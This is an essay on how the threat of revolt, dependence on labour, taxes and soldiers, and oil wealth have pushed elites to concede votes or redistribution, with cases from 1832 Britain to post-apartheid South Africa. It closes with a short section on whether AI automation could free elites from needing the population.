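The most serious omission is repression. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) added it in a companion paper, *Democratization or Repression?*, which considers three kinds of elite. A tough elite can put down a revolt without loss, a flexible one can do it with some loss, and a weak one can't do it at all. If the poor know which kind they face, the tough elite represses, the flexible one makes a limited concession, and the weak one gives everyone the vote. If they don't know, a limited concession is dangerous because it may look like weakness and encourage the revolt it was meant to prevent. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full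 democracy.

Limited concessions can backfire by showing that a ruler is weak. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Louis XVI's decision to summon the Estates-General. But the tsar's promises of October 1905 split his opponents and helped him survive.

Repression also changes the model's prediction about inequality, because the rich lose more from democracy in a more unequal society and so have more reason to fight it. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy is most likely at intermediate levels of inequality. The poor have little reason to revolt in a very equal society, and the rich would rather use force than share in a very unequal one. This is almost the opposite of the popular claim that the most extreme inequality is the least likely to last.

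### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

The theory is hard to test because nobody can directly observe how frightened an elite is. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions abroad as an indirect measure of this fear. A king who hears that crowds have overthrown his neighbour has reason to worry about his own crowds, even if they have done nothing yet. In March 1848, for example, fighting broke out in Vienna and then in Berlin. Within days, the Danish king offered a liberal constitution to the people gathering outside his palace.

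Aidt and Jensen studied European countries from 1820 to 1938. An additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform. For a country with a 4% chance of reform in a given year, that increase would raise the chance to about 7%.

They allowed for national income, education, war, inequality and shocks that affected all of Europe. They calculated that unmeasured factors would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole link. That makes a coincidence unlikely, but doesn't prove that fear was the reason. News of a revolution also spreads ideas, and may persuade some members of the elite that reform is right. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon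 and colleagues quote a further objection from the economist Roger Congleton, that governments adopted nearly all these reforms through their normal constitutional procedures and that many large demonstrations led to no clear reform.

Sweden in 1918 fits the theory well. Swedish men had gained the vote for one house of parliament in 1909, but the Conservatives kept control of the other through rules that gave richer people more votes. They blocked further reform until November 1918, when revolution had reached Germany and Swedish workers were protesting over food and the vote. Upper-class Swedes feared that revolution would spread to Sweden, and the Conservatives gave way. Acemoglu and Robinson cite figures that show no redistribution by the Swedish state before 1920 and a sharp rise afterwards. The richest Swedes' share of wealth also began to fall around then, but the fall depended on the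 governments that Swedes later elected.

### The Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832 no more than 3% of people in England could vote. Landowners controlled many seats in Parliament, while Manchester and Birmingham had none of their own. Earl Grey, the Whig leader, became prime minister in November 1830, at the height of the Swing riots. He said he wanted to reform Parliament "to prevent the necessity of revolution."

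Grey's bill passed its first major vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. He then called an election and won a solid majority. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and it became law only after large protests in May 1832 and the king's promise to appoint enough new lords to pass it.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots affected the 1831 election. They counted how many of the 2,818 Swing riots had taken place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies, who supported reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, held before most of them, so they had not simply broken out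 in places that already favoured the Whigs.

The reformers' share of English seats rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but their figures suggest closer to a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would add about 4.5 points at their estimate of 0.47 points per riot. Aidt and Franck also used road distance from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, as an instrument for the number of riots. This and other methods gave effects two to five times as large, and the larger estimates would account for the whole rise. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the riots probably helped the Whigs win.

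Members of Parliament (MPs) seem to have reacted differently from voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied the vote that the bill had survived by a margin of one. Violence in towns made MPs somewhat more likely to support reform, but violence in the countryside did not. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than either, and so did the MPs' own interests, such as whether their county stood to gain seats. Most MPs had a home in London, so hayrick burnings may have alarmed them less than they alarmed voters who lived nearby.

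*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2021) argues that the Whigs were mainly worried about the king. The monarch received money for life to run the civilian government, and ministers used it to buy MPs' loyalty with jobs and pensions. England's landowners had refused for more than a century to create professional police forces because the Crown would have controlled them. In 1831 the Whigs put the money for civilian government under Parliament's control. The next year they reduced the influence of the Crown and the great lords over elections, and in 1835 they required 178 towns to set up police forces.

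In the average period studied, fewer than 10% of parliamentary speeches on reform mentioned disorder, while more than 20% usually mentioned the excessive influence of the Crown and the lords. Over the previous eighty years, newspaper discussion of reform had not risen and fallen with reports of riots. The speeches may understate politicians' fear of revolution, however, because admitting it in public might have encouraged the rioters.

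Cox and colleagues accept that nearby riots won votes for the Whigs, but they attribute this to the cost of protecting property. Without police, landowners had to protect their own barns and pay for volunteer cavalry, and spending on the cavalry roughly tripled in 1831. Cox and colleagues argue that rich people near the riots had larger bills but no special information about the chance of a revolution, since the rich read the same newspapers and wrote to one another constantly. Towns near an average amount of rioting later spent about 77% more per person on their new police than towns with none nearby.

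The riots probably made property owners keener on reform, whether out of fear or because of the cost. The two motives are hard to separate, since someone whose neighbour's barn has burned down is likely to have both. But the reform did very little for the rioters. It gave the vote to middle-class householders, roughly doubling the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the population. Farm labourers instead faced new police forces nearby and, in 1834, the New Poor Law.

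The 1832 Act is therefore a poor example of the model's mechanism, which requires the poor to become a majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson say in a footnote that extending the vote to a smaller group would not work as a commitment to redistribute. The Act could still have made revolution less likely by giving the middle class a reason not to join the poor. Such a concession to the people just outside the elite can leave everyone else worse off.

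### Pensions, land and relief

Elites have also made concessions to the poor without giving them more political power. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, banned socialist organisations and newspapers in 1878. He then introduced insurance for sickness in 1883, for accidents in 1884, and for disability and old age in 1889. He was open about hoping that pensions would make workers less interested in revolution.

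The insurance cost the rich little at first. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance, and the old-age pension began at 70, an age most of them would not reach. The insurance also failed to win workers over. The Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about 6% in 1881 to nearly 20% in 1890, when the ban lapsed, and to about 35% in 1912.

Germany doesn't fit the Acemoglu–Robinson model as neatly as Acemoglu and Robinson suggest. German men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament, although it couldn't choose the government, and Prussia, by far the largest state, gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Bismarck also used both repression and concessions, rather than choosing one. His social insurance outlasted the threat that produced it by more than a century, whereas the model predicts that payments made without a transfer of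 power will stop. Workers who had paid contributions for years had a legal claim that later governments would have found hard to cancel.

The Bolshevik revolution of 1917 frightened elites across Europe at almost the same time. In 1919 the Bolsheviks founded the Comintern to spread communist revolution to other countries. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that both events made labour movements stronger and more ambitious, and elites more willing to make concessions. They use Norwegian archives to show how fear of revolution changed policy there. Norway introduced an eight-hour working day in 1919, the year its Labour Party joined the Comintern.

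Rasmussen and Knutsen compared countries by using representation at the Comintern's 1919 meeting as a sign of a credible revolutionary threat. Countries under greater threat expanded their social policies more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. The measure is rough, because few foreigners could reach Moscow during the civil war and many delegates already lived in Russia. Countries with strong revolutionary movements also tended to have strong unions and socialist parties, which could have won some of these policies without the threat of revolution. The Norwegian archives can reveal motives that statistics can't, because they record what members of the elite said among themselves.

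Fear of communism also led to land reform in East Asia. Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953, and South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a 1949 reform. Both countries stayed fairly equal for decades without becoming democracies. Taiwan's governor said he had feared that communists would exploit unrest in the villages. But Taiwan's rulers had just fled there from mainland China and owned little land on the island, so they were giving away other people's wealth, as army officers later did in Peru.

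In the United States, hundreds of riots broke out in Black neighbourhoods between 1964 and 1968. The number of families receiving the main cash benefit for poor parents rose from about 745,000 in 1960 to around 3 million in 1972. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments expand relief to calm disorder and, once order returns, cut it to push people back into badly paid work.

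Later researchers disagreed about how much of the increase came from the riots. Robert Albritton (1979) attributed it mainly to changes in federal welfare law in 1965. The Supreme Court also struck down several state rules used to turn applicants away. Larry Isaac and William Kelly (1981) found more support for Piven and Cloward in national figures over time than in comparisons between cities. Richard Fording (2001) found that states responded to Black unrest by expanding both relief and imprisonment, which suggests that concession and repression often go together.

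Riots can also create opposition to redistribution. Omar Wasow (2020) found that white voters living near nonviolent civil rights protests became more likely to vote Democratic, while those near violent protests became more likely to vote Republican. He estimates that the violence probably decided the 1968 presidential election for Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order.

The decline in American relief after the riots fits the idea that payments lapse when a threat passes. The typical state's benefit lost about half its value to inflation between 1970 and the mid-1990s, and in 1996 Congress ended the legal right to it. Recipients could vote throughout, but they were a minority, and in the model the vote protects redistribution only because most voters are poor.

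### How much the vote redistributes

Britain's 1867 reform fits the model more closely. It followed an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park, and it raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, making working-class men the majority of voters in the towns. Some historians think that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli was mainly trying to outbid the Liberals for new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson object that his party lost the next election, and that the law added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the Conservatives were strong. But the defeat does not rule out that motive, and both parties may have wanted credit for a change they thought they could no longer stop.

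The vote led to redistribution, but slowly. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and between 1906 and 1914 Liberal governments introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance. Taxes rose from about 8% of national income in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, though much of that increase came with the First World War. By one disputed estimate, the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. But the share of wealth owned by the richest 1% kept rising for almost half a century after 1867.

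Evidence from recent decades raises more doubts about the theory. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) examined whether conflict between rich and poor played a part in each move to democracy between 1980 and 2000. They found such conflict in just over half of the cases, even though they included cases where economic grievances were only one of the crowd's motives. In others, foreign pressure or a split among the rulers was enough. Panama, for instance, became a democracy after the United States invaded it in 1989. Many of the transitions also took place in very unequal countries, where the rich should have had the most reason to resist.

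Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo argue in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that many elites accept democracy because they have written its rules. More than two-thirds of the countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under a constitution inherited from the outgoing regime. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution provided for unelected senators. His government also designed an electoral system in which the second-placed list could win half the seats in a district with just over a third of the vote. These rules allowed the right to block major reforms for years after he left the presidency in 1990. Albertus and Menaldo find that democracies with inherited constitutions redistribute less than those that began without one.

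In their model, Acemoglu and Robinson treat the vote as a reliable promise to redistribute, but their later research with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo found mixed results. The four compared countries before and after they became democratic, using data from 1960 to 2010. Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16% in the long run, for example from 20% to just over 23%, but it had no consistent effect on inequality.

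Part of the reason may be that the inequality data are poor. The researchers also suggest that the rich can keep their influence through lobbying, control of parties or private force, and that middle-class voters may direct public spending to themselves. Democracy can also create opportunities that some people are better placed to use. When apartheid ended in South Africa, Black professionals and officials could move into jobs that the law had reserved for whites, which widened the gap between them and the Black poor.

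Democracies with similar income inequality before taxes and benefits also redistribute very different amounts. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares the United States, Britain and Finland in 2019. Their income Ginis were between 0.505 and 0.512 before taxes and benefits, but afterwards were 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland. Ova interprets this as elites redistributing just enough to prevent revolt, but doesn't measure how close any of the three countries is to revolt. Finland redistributes the most, yet its rich seem unlikely to face a greater threat of revolt than America's.

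## Were elites safer when they did not need the population?

Much of the redistribution elites have conceded came from governments that needed their people to dig coal, pay taxes or fight. An insulated elite, whose income and protection do not depend on most people's work, taxes or military service, would have less reason to bargain. No elite has been completely insulated, but slave-owners, oil monarchs and South Africa's white minority each came close in some respects.

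### Four kinds of dependence

An elite can depend on people's labour, taxes, military service and consent, and people can withhold each of these. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay and soldiers can refuse to fight. Consent here means a willingness to obey without a guard present. An elite depends on it when it lacks the resources to rule by force.

An elite can need people's labour without needing their consent. Suppose a worker on a sugar estate produces sugar worth 10 coins a year. A free worker would demand 6, which leaves the owner 4. An enslaved worker costs 3 coins to feed and 2 to guard, which leaves 5, so the owner prefers force. If strikes and sabotage cut the worker's output to 8 coins and raise the cost of guards to 3, force leaves only 2, and the owner does better by paying the wage.

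Being needed helps workers only if they can make coercion expensive. Even then, an owner may refuse to make concessions if someone else pays for the guards.

### Saint-Domingue: a slave revolt that won

In 1789 Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was France's richest colony. According to Macmillan's *Revolutionary Aspirations in Saint-Domingue*, it had 500,000 enslaved people and some 40,000 free people of African or mixed descent, who called themselves free people of colour. World History Edu's *The Haitian Revolution* puts the free people of colour at 28,000 and the white population at around 40,000. Enslaved people therefore outnumbered whites by about twelve to one.

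The planters had kept control for decades despite these numbers, but after 1789 free people in the colony began to fight among themselves. Rich whites wanted more say over the colony's trade, while free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves, demanded the same rights as whites. According to TheCollector's *The Haitian Revolution*, poorer whites resented French taxes and favoured independence, but still believed in slavery. Enslaved people in the north revolted in August 1791.

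By 1793 France was also at war with Britain and Spain, and both invaded the colony. Spain recruited many of the rebels, including Toussaint Louverture, who became their ablest commander. French officials in the colony badly needed soldiers, so they offered freedom to men who would fight for France, and in August 1793 they declared everyone in the north free. The government in Paris abolished slavery throughout its colonies in February 1794, and Louverture soon changed sides. Enslaved people had far more bargaining power once France needed them as soldiers than when the planters wanted only their labour.

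In 1802 Napoleon sent an army under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc, to retake control. Leclerc captured Louverture and won over several Black generals, but they rebelled again after hearing that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. The historian Philippe Girard sees good reason to credit the French defeat to the rebels' courage and guerrilla tactics, a yellow fever epidemic, and renewed war with Britain. Yellow fever killed Leclerc, and the British navy cut off French supplies. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

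The revolution destroyed the planters as a class, and in 1804 Haiti's first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the French who remained. Haiti's leaders at first used soldiers to keep freed people working on the plantations, because exports paid for the army. Many people left anyway to farm their own plots, and over the following decades small farms replaced most of the large estates.

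### The bill from France

France still made Haitians pay for their freedom. In 1825, with French gunboats offshore, Haiti agreed to lower its customs duties on French imports and to pay 150 million francs to compensate the former plantation owners (Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, 2022, *A Debt of Dishonor*). In return, Charles X granted Haiti its independence.

BnF's *Haiti's independence debt* puts the total at no less than ten times the Haitian government's annual revenue, but it may have been much higher. The New York Times' *Haiti's Lost Billions* cites the nineteenth-century historian Beaubrun Ardouin, who put the first of the five yearly payments alone at about six times that year's revenue. At that rate, the full sum would be about thirty times annual revenue.

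Haiti borrowed 30 million francs in France to make the first payment, so it also owed interest and commissions to French bankers. France later reduced the indemnity to 90 million francs. According to the Wilson Center, The New York Times calculated that Haiti probably paid 112 million francs in all, or about $560 million in today's money. Much of this came from taxes on coffee, which small farmers grew.

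Haiti's former planters never got their land back, but France used warships to force the people they had enslaved, and those people's descendants, to compensate the planters for it. *How Haiti paid for its freedom* (UN News, 2025) reports that in April 2025, exactly 200 years after Charles X decreed the payment, a United Nations forum heard calls for France to return the money.

### Jamaica: a slave revolt that lost

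In 1831 Jamaica's 300,000 enslaved people outnumbered whites by twelve to one, according to BlackPast's *The Baptist War (1831-1832)*, about the same ratio as in Saint-Domingue. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned to use the planters' need for labour against them. Under his plan, described in Making Freedom's *Jamaica Rebellion*, enslaved people would refuse to work after Christmas unless they received wages. The owners refused, rebels burned the Kensington estate, and the strike became a rebellion of around 60,000 people, a fifth of the enslaved population.

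The militia and the British army defeated the rebellion within weeks. About 500 enslaved people reportedly died as a result (Ward 2022, *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*). The Gazette's *This month in history* reports that more than 200 died in the fighting, along with 14 planters, and that the authorities executed more than 300 after trials.

The proportion of enslaved people can't explain why only one of the revolts succeeded. Britain was at peace in 1831 and its navy controlled the sea, so no rival empire was likely to arm the rebels. Jamaica's assembly had also given free people of colour equal civil rights in 1830, which made them less likely to join a revolt.

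The planters depended on British troops. In Barbados in 1816, rebels had taken over half the island before the militia and the West India Regiment, a British unit made up largely of Black soldiers, stopped them within three days. Afterwards, a white Barbadian wrote that whites held the islands by "a very precarious tenure – that of military strength only", according to Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions*.

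Relying on Britain protected the planters from the people they enslaved, but it also left them subject to Parliament, which abolished slavery in 1833. Tribune's *Jamaica's Christmas Rebellion* (2021) says that the rebellion directly caused the Abolition Act. The Gazette says only that many people think it sped the law up. The Gazette's claim is easier to defend, because British campaigners had already organised huge petitions against slavery, and the Reform Act of 1832 had abolished many of the seats that defenders of slavery held in Parliament. The rebellion probably helped by making slavery look expensive and dangerous to maintain.

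Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. It also required most freed people to work for their former owners as "apprentices", unpaid for most of the week, until 1838. Emancipation was still an enormous gain, since people could now leave a plantation or demand a wage. But British taxpayers funded the compensation, and the planters kept their land. History Today says that extreme inequality continued. It cites the historian Hilary Beckles for the claim that colonial forces killed more Black people putting down Caribbean revolts in the fifty years after 1838 than in the fifty years before.

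### Oil in place of taxes

A rentier state gets more of its revenue from resources, such as oil, than from taxing its people. Suppose two governments each spend 100 coins a year. One raises all of it in taxes, so it loses 50 coins if half of its taxpayers stop paying. The other gets 90 coins from oil and 10 from taxes, so it would lose only 5. The oil-funded government can also use its oil money to keep citizens content with public jobs and cheap fuel, and to pay police to control those who are still unhappy.

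Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. He also found robust evidence that it increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions in low- and middle-income countries, makes violent conflict more likely to break out. Oil may therefore make a ruler harder to remove even where it gives people more to fight over.

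Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken a correlation between oil and dictatorship for causation. A country with weak courts and few industries may stay a dictatorship for those reasons and depend on oil because it produces little else. Comparing it with Denmark would make oil look responsible for the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more authoritarian.

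Andersen and Ross replied that this long history mixes two different periods. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many producing countries took over their oil industries. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy in the later period. That fits the theory, since a ruler can't pay police with oil money that goes to shareholders in London or New York. But it means the evidence covers only a few decades, and Ross narrowed the claim after critics challenged the broader version. Oil probably helps dictators survive, though it is hard to say how much.

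### The Gulf, Iran and Libya

The Gulf monarchies are the closest modern examples of insulated elites. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and the government can deport them if they strike. All the Gulf monarchs kept their thrones through the Arab Spring. When it began, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, including housing, higher public wages and 60,000 jobs in the ministry that runs the police. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, or about $3,600, and free basic food for more than a year.

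These payments also show that insulated elites sometimes share their wealth. The Gulf's rulers needed very little tax or labour from their citizens but gave them large benefits, partly because they feared unrest. They could afford to be generous because there were few citizens. The foreign workers who built the cities got almost none of these benefits.

Bahrain had less oil money than its neighbours. Before its protests began, it promised each family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650), but this didn't prevent them. The monarchy survived by using force, with the support of Saudi troops and Emirati police, and its neighbours later pledged $10 billion in aid.

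Iran's shah had far more oil than Bahrain's king, but he still needed Iranians to pump it. In late 1978 about 37,000 oil workers went on strike, and production soon fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The strike did more damage than a tax boycott could have, because so much of the government's income came from one industry. Merchants and clergy who opposed the shah had their own money, so he couldn't control them by cutting off state funds. The United States had sold him many of his weapons but sent no troops to save him, and his conscript army stopped defending him in February 1979.

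In Libya, oil provided most of the government's revenue. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's government promised each family 500 dinars (about $400) and some public employees pay rises of up to 150%. By then he had lost control of much of the east, including important oil ports. Foreign governments froze his assets abroad, and NATO bombed his forces. Outside powers had helped Bahrain's king days before the bombing began, but in Libya they helped the rebels.

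Oil revenue lets a ruler do without most taxpayers, but he still depends on oil workers, foreign buyers and soldiers. If any of these groups abandons him, his government can collapse quickly.

### South Africa: an economy that needed Black workers

White South Africans made up about a seventh of the country's population in the late 1980s but held nearly all political power and most of the wealth. The government drew most of its taxes from white people and companies, and conscripted only white men into the army, although the police employed many Black officers. But the mines, factories and farms relied on Black workers.

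Apartheid was partly an attempt to use Black people's labour without needing their consent. The government assigned them to "homelands", stripped millions of their citizenship when it declared some of these territories independent, and used pass laws to remove those who lacked permission to live in the cities. This worked best with unskilled migrants, whom a mine could quickly replace, and less well as factories came to need experienced workers who lived nearby.

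Black workers struck across Durban in 1973, and the government legalised their unions in 1979. Strikes, consumer boycotts and revolts in Black townships then reduced business profits during the 1980s, and in 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their loans. In *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), the political scientist Elisabeth Wood argued that unrest made apartheid so unprofitable that business leaders came to prefer a negotiated settlement. In her account, business leaders across the economy made the same calculation as the sugar planter in the earlier example made for one estate.

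Workers were not always strong enough to win. In 1987 some 300,000 miners struck for three weeks, and the companies dismissed about 50,000 of them without meeting their wage demands. Sanctions also put pressure on the government, and the end of the Cold War made a settlement less frightening to whites. Black South Africans finally voted in a national election in 1994, more than twenty years after the Durban strikes.

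Political power changed hands, but wealth remained extremely concentrated. The richest tenth of South Africans own 86% of all wealth, and the richest 3,500 people own 15%, more than the poorest 90% combined, according to *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993–2017* (Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin, 2022). Chatterjee and colleagues found no sign that this concentration had declined since apartheid ended. The top tenth's share stayed between 80% and 90% throughout the period, compared with less than 55% in France and Britain, according to *Inequality*, The Citizen's report on the same research.

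Incomes changed more. *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Czajka and Gethin, 2025) combines surveys, tax records and government budgets to track incomes from 1993 to 2019.

| South Africa, before taxes and benefits | 1993 | Mid-2000s | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average white income compared with average Black income | 15.7 times | 17 times | 9 times |
| Gini coefficient for income | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

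Almost half of the narrowing of the racial gap after the mid-2000s came from exceptional income growth among the richest tenth of Black South Africans. By Czajka and Gethin's count, which includes public services such as schools and clinics, the state also increased its net transfer to the poorer nine-tenths of Black South Africans from 12.7% of national income in 1993 to 19% in 2019. Over the same period, the richest tenth went from receiving a small net transfer to making a net contribution of 6.5% of national income. The net transfer to Black South Africans as a group therefore stayed at about 13% of national income, and the increase for the poorer nine-tenths came mostly from the richest tenth.

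The end of apartheid fits the idea that workers can win political power when elites need their labor, but it gives much less support to the idea that they will then gain wealth. The negotiated constitution protected property. The government could still expropriate land if it paid compensation, but for years it mostly bought farms from willing sellers.

### Conscripts and taxes on the rich

The large armies of the twentieth century made elites in richer countries depend on ordinary people in another way. A conscripted factory worker earns a soldier's wage and may be killed, while his employer stays at home and sells shells to the government at a profit. The worker's family can reasonably say that the employer owes something extra.

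In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage argue that this appeal to fairness explains why taxes on the rich rose so high. They collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries, mostly in western Europe and North America, from 1800 onwards. The rates were very low in the nineteenth century, rose steeply in the era of the world wars, and later fell. People had argued for centuries that the rich should pay more because they could afford to. Scheve and Stasavage think this argument rarely succeeded until parties on the left could add that the rich owed compensation for other people's sacrifice in war.

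Their theory is a rival to Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which extending the vote leads to redistribution. Scheve and Stasavage tested both explanations on two centuries of inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), and found very strong evidence for mass mobilisation and little for the extension of the vote. Juliana Londoño Vélez similarly found that income taxes became much more progressive in wars that put more than 2% of the population in uniform, and stayed so after the fighting ended (summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015).

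War also leaves enormous debts, and governments may tax the rich simply because the rich have the money. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separated the effect of debt from the effect of deaths by comparing constituencies. Britain's war debt was the same for all of them, but some lost many more men than others. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers killed in the First World War to the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. For each additional percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. MPs from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed such taxes. In a 1920 debate on taxation, the MP Jack Lawson asked whether ordinary people would be "compelled to pay in money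 as they have paid largely in blood and tears."

The effect on elections was modest. A rise of three percentage points in the death rate would have given left-wing candidates another 91 seats in total across seven general elections. Tchaouchev also accepts that debt probably mattered. A separate study of Germany linked heavier local losses to more support for the extreme right, so deaths in war do not always move voters to the left.

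According to *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020), mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. Conscription gives poorer people a strong argument for taxing the rich, but the rich can still spend money to oppose those taxes.

### Why armies grew and shrank

Governments may share more when they need soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that the railway did the most to create that need. Earlier armies had to carry their food or take it from the surrounding land, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could supply far more men, and the telegraph helped generals to command them.

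In years of war, the average army grew from about 480,000 soldiers in the nineteenth century to nearly 2.8 million in the twentieth, and the share of the population in uniform doubled from 1.7% to 3.4%. France's revolutionary and Napoleonic armies peaked at about 2.7% of the population, compared with more than 15% in the First World War. Conscription also became broader, since rich men could often pay a substitute to serve for them until well into the nineteenth century.

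Another explanation is that countries preparing for war built more railways. Onorato and colleagues tested this partly by comparing Britain's army with its navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%. Other differences between fighting on land and at sea could account for part of that gap, but the evidence that railways helped armies grow is fairly strong.

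The evidence that precision weapons then made armies smaller is weaker. After 1970 the share of the population that great powers mobilised for war fell by about two percentage points, roughly reversing the rise that had come with the railways. But few great powers fought wars in those years, and the link between cruise missiles and lower mobilisation disappears if the two world wars are left out of the data. Nuclear weapons and the lack of another world war may have mattered more.

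### Did the end of the draft weaken ordinary people?

Scheve told Stanford News (2016) that nobody should expect the high top tax rates of the post-war decades to return, because future wars are more likely to involve drones and professional soldiers than mass armies. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and cut its top income tax rate from 70% to 28% during the 1980s, which fits his theory.

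Other countries fit less well. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 but kept a top rate of 83% on earnings until 1979. Sweden still had conscription when it abolished its inheritance tax in 2004. Such gaps are consistent with Scheve and Stasavage's theory, which depends on the sacrifices of a major war rather than the draft itself, because voters gradually forget those sacrifices. But governments in the 1980s also cut taxes because they feared money would move abroad or believed high rates discouraged work.

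Governments have also continued to spend on ordinary people without needing them as soldiers. Across the twenty countries, revenue rose from 20% of GDP in 1950 to 43% in recent years, even as top tax rates fell. Much of the increase paid for pensions, health care and schools. The end of mass warfare probably made it harder to demand that the rich pay more, but the welfare state kept growing. Workers still produced the income, paid most of the taxes and had the vote.

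Mass armies may not be gone for good, either. Russia and Ukraine have each kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the field since 2022, even though drones do much of the killing. Ukraine raised its wartime income levy from 1.5% to 5% for most taxpayers in late 2024, and Russia introduced a more progressive income tax in 2025 with a top rate of 22%. Both taxes are far lower than those imposed on the rich during the world wars.

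### The cases compared

Elites in these cases were somewhat safer when they needed less from the population, but all of them still depended on someone. The planters needed British or French troops, Bahrain's king needed his neighbours, and the shah needed his oil workers and conscripts. These cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, so they can't show how often insulated elites survive. They suggest that a small group that controls an elite's income or protection can matter more than a large population without that control.

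| Case | What the elite needed from the population | Outside support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Labour, then soldiers as well | France abolished slavery, then failed to retake the colony | The planters lost everything, but Haiti later had to compensate them |
| Jamaica, 1831–38 | Labour | British troops until Parliament turned against slavery | The revolt failed; owners later lost their slaves but received compensation and kept their land |
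| Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, 2011 | Little labour or tax, but some consent | Foreign workers, oil buyers and Western allies | Rulers stayed and increased spending on citizens |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Some labour and little tax; few soldiers from the Shia majority | Saudi troops, Emirati police and Gulf aid | The monarchy crushed the protests |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Oil workers and conscripts, but little tax | American weapons, but no troops | The shah fell |
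| Libya, 2011 | Soldiers and some oil workers, but little tax | NATO fought for the rebels | Gaddafi fell |
| South Africa, 1973–94 | Black labour, but mostly white taxes and soldiers | Shrinking because of sanctions and the loss of foreign loans | The white minority gave up political power, but wealth stayed concentrated |
| Rich countries in the world wars | Labour, taxes, soldiers and consent | Allies, in most cases | Taxes on the rich rose sharply, then fell decades later |

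## Would these pressures still work in an automated economy?

Jamaica's planters needed British troops, and Iran's shah needed oil workers and conscripts. In an automated economy, the people who own the machines might need neither workers nor soldiers. They would lose nothing in a strike, and if machines also did the policing, a ruler would no longer have to fear that his forces would refuse to fire on a crowd.

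### An elite that needs nobody

Rudolf Laine made this argument in a December 2024 essay on what happens to money and power after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, a later essay by Luke Drago, Laine's main claim was that AI which replaces labour "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans". Today, a rich person who wants something done has to hire able people, who can refuse, resign or ask for more. If software had the same abilities and its owner could copy it at will, money would buy results without this bargaining.

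Drago compares AI to oil. A rentier state has little financial reason to educate its people or help their businesses. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It might depend even less on its people, since AI could eventually run its own industry, whereas the shah's oil stopped flowing when his workers went on strike.

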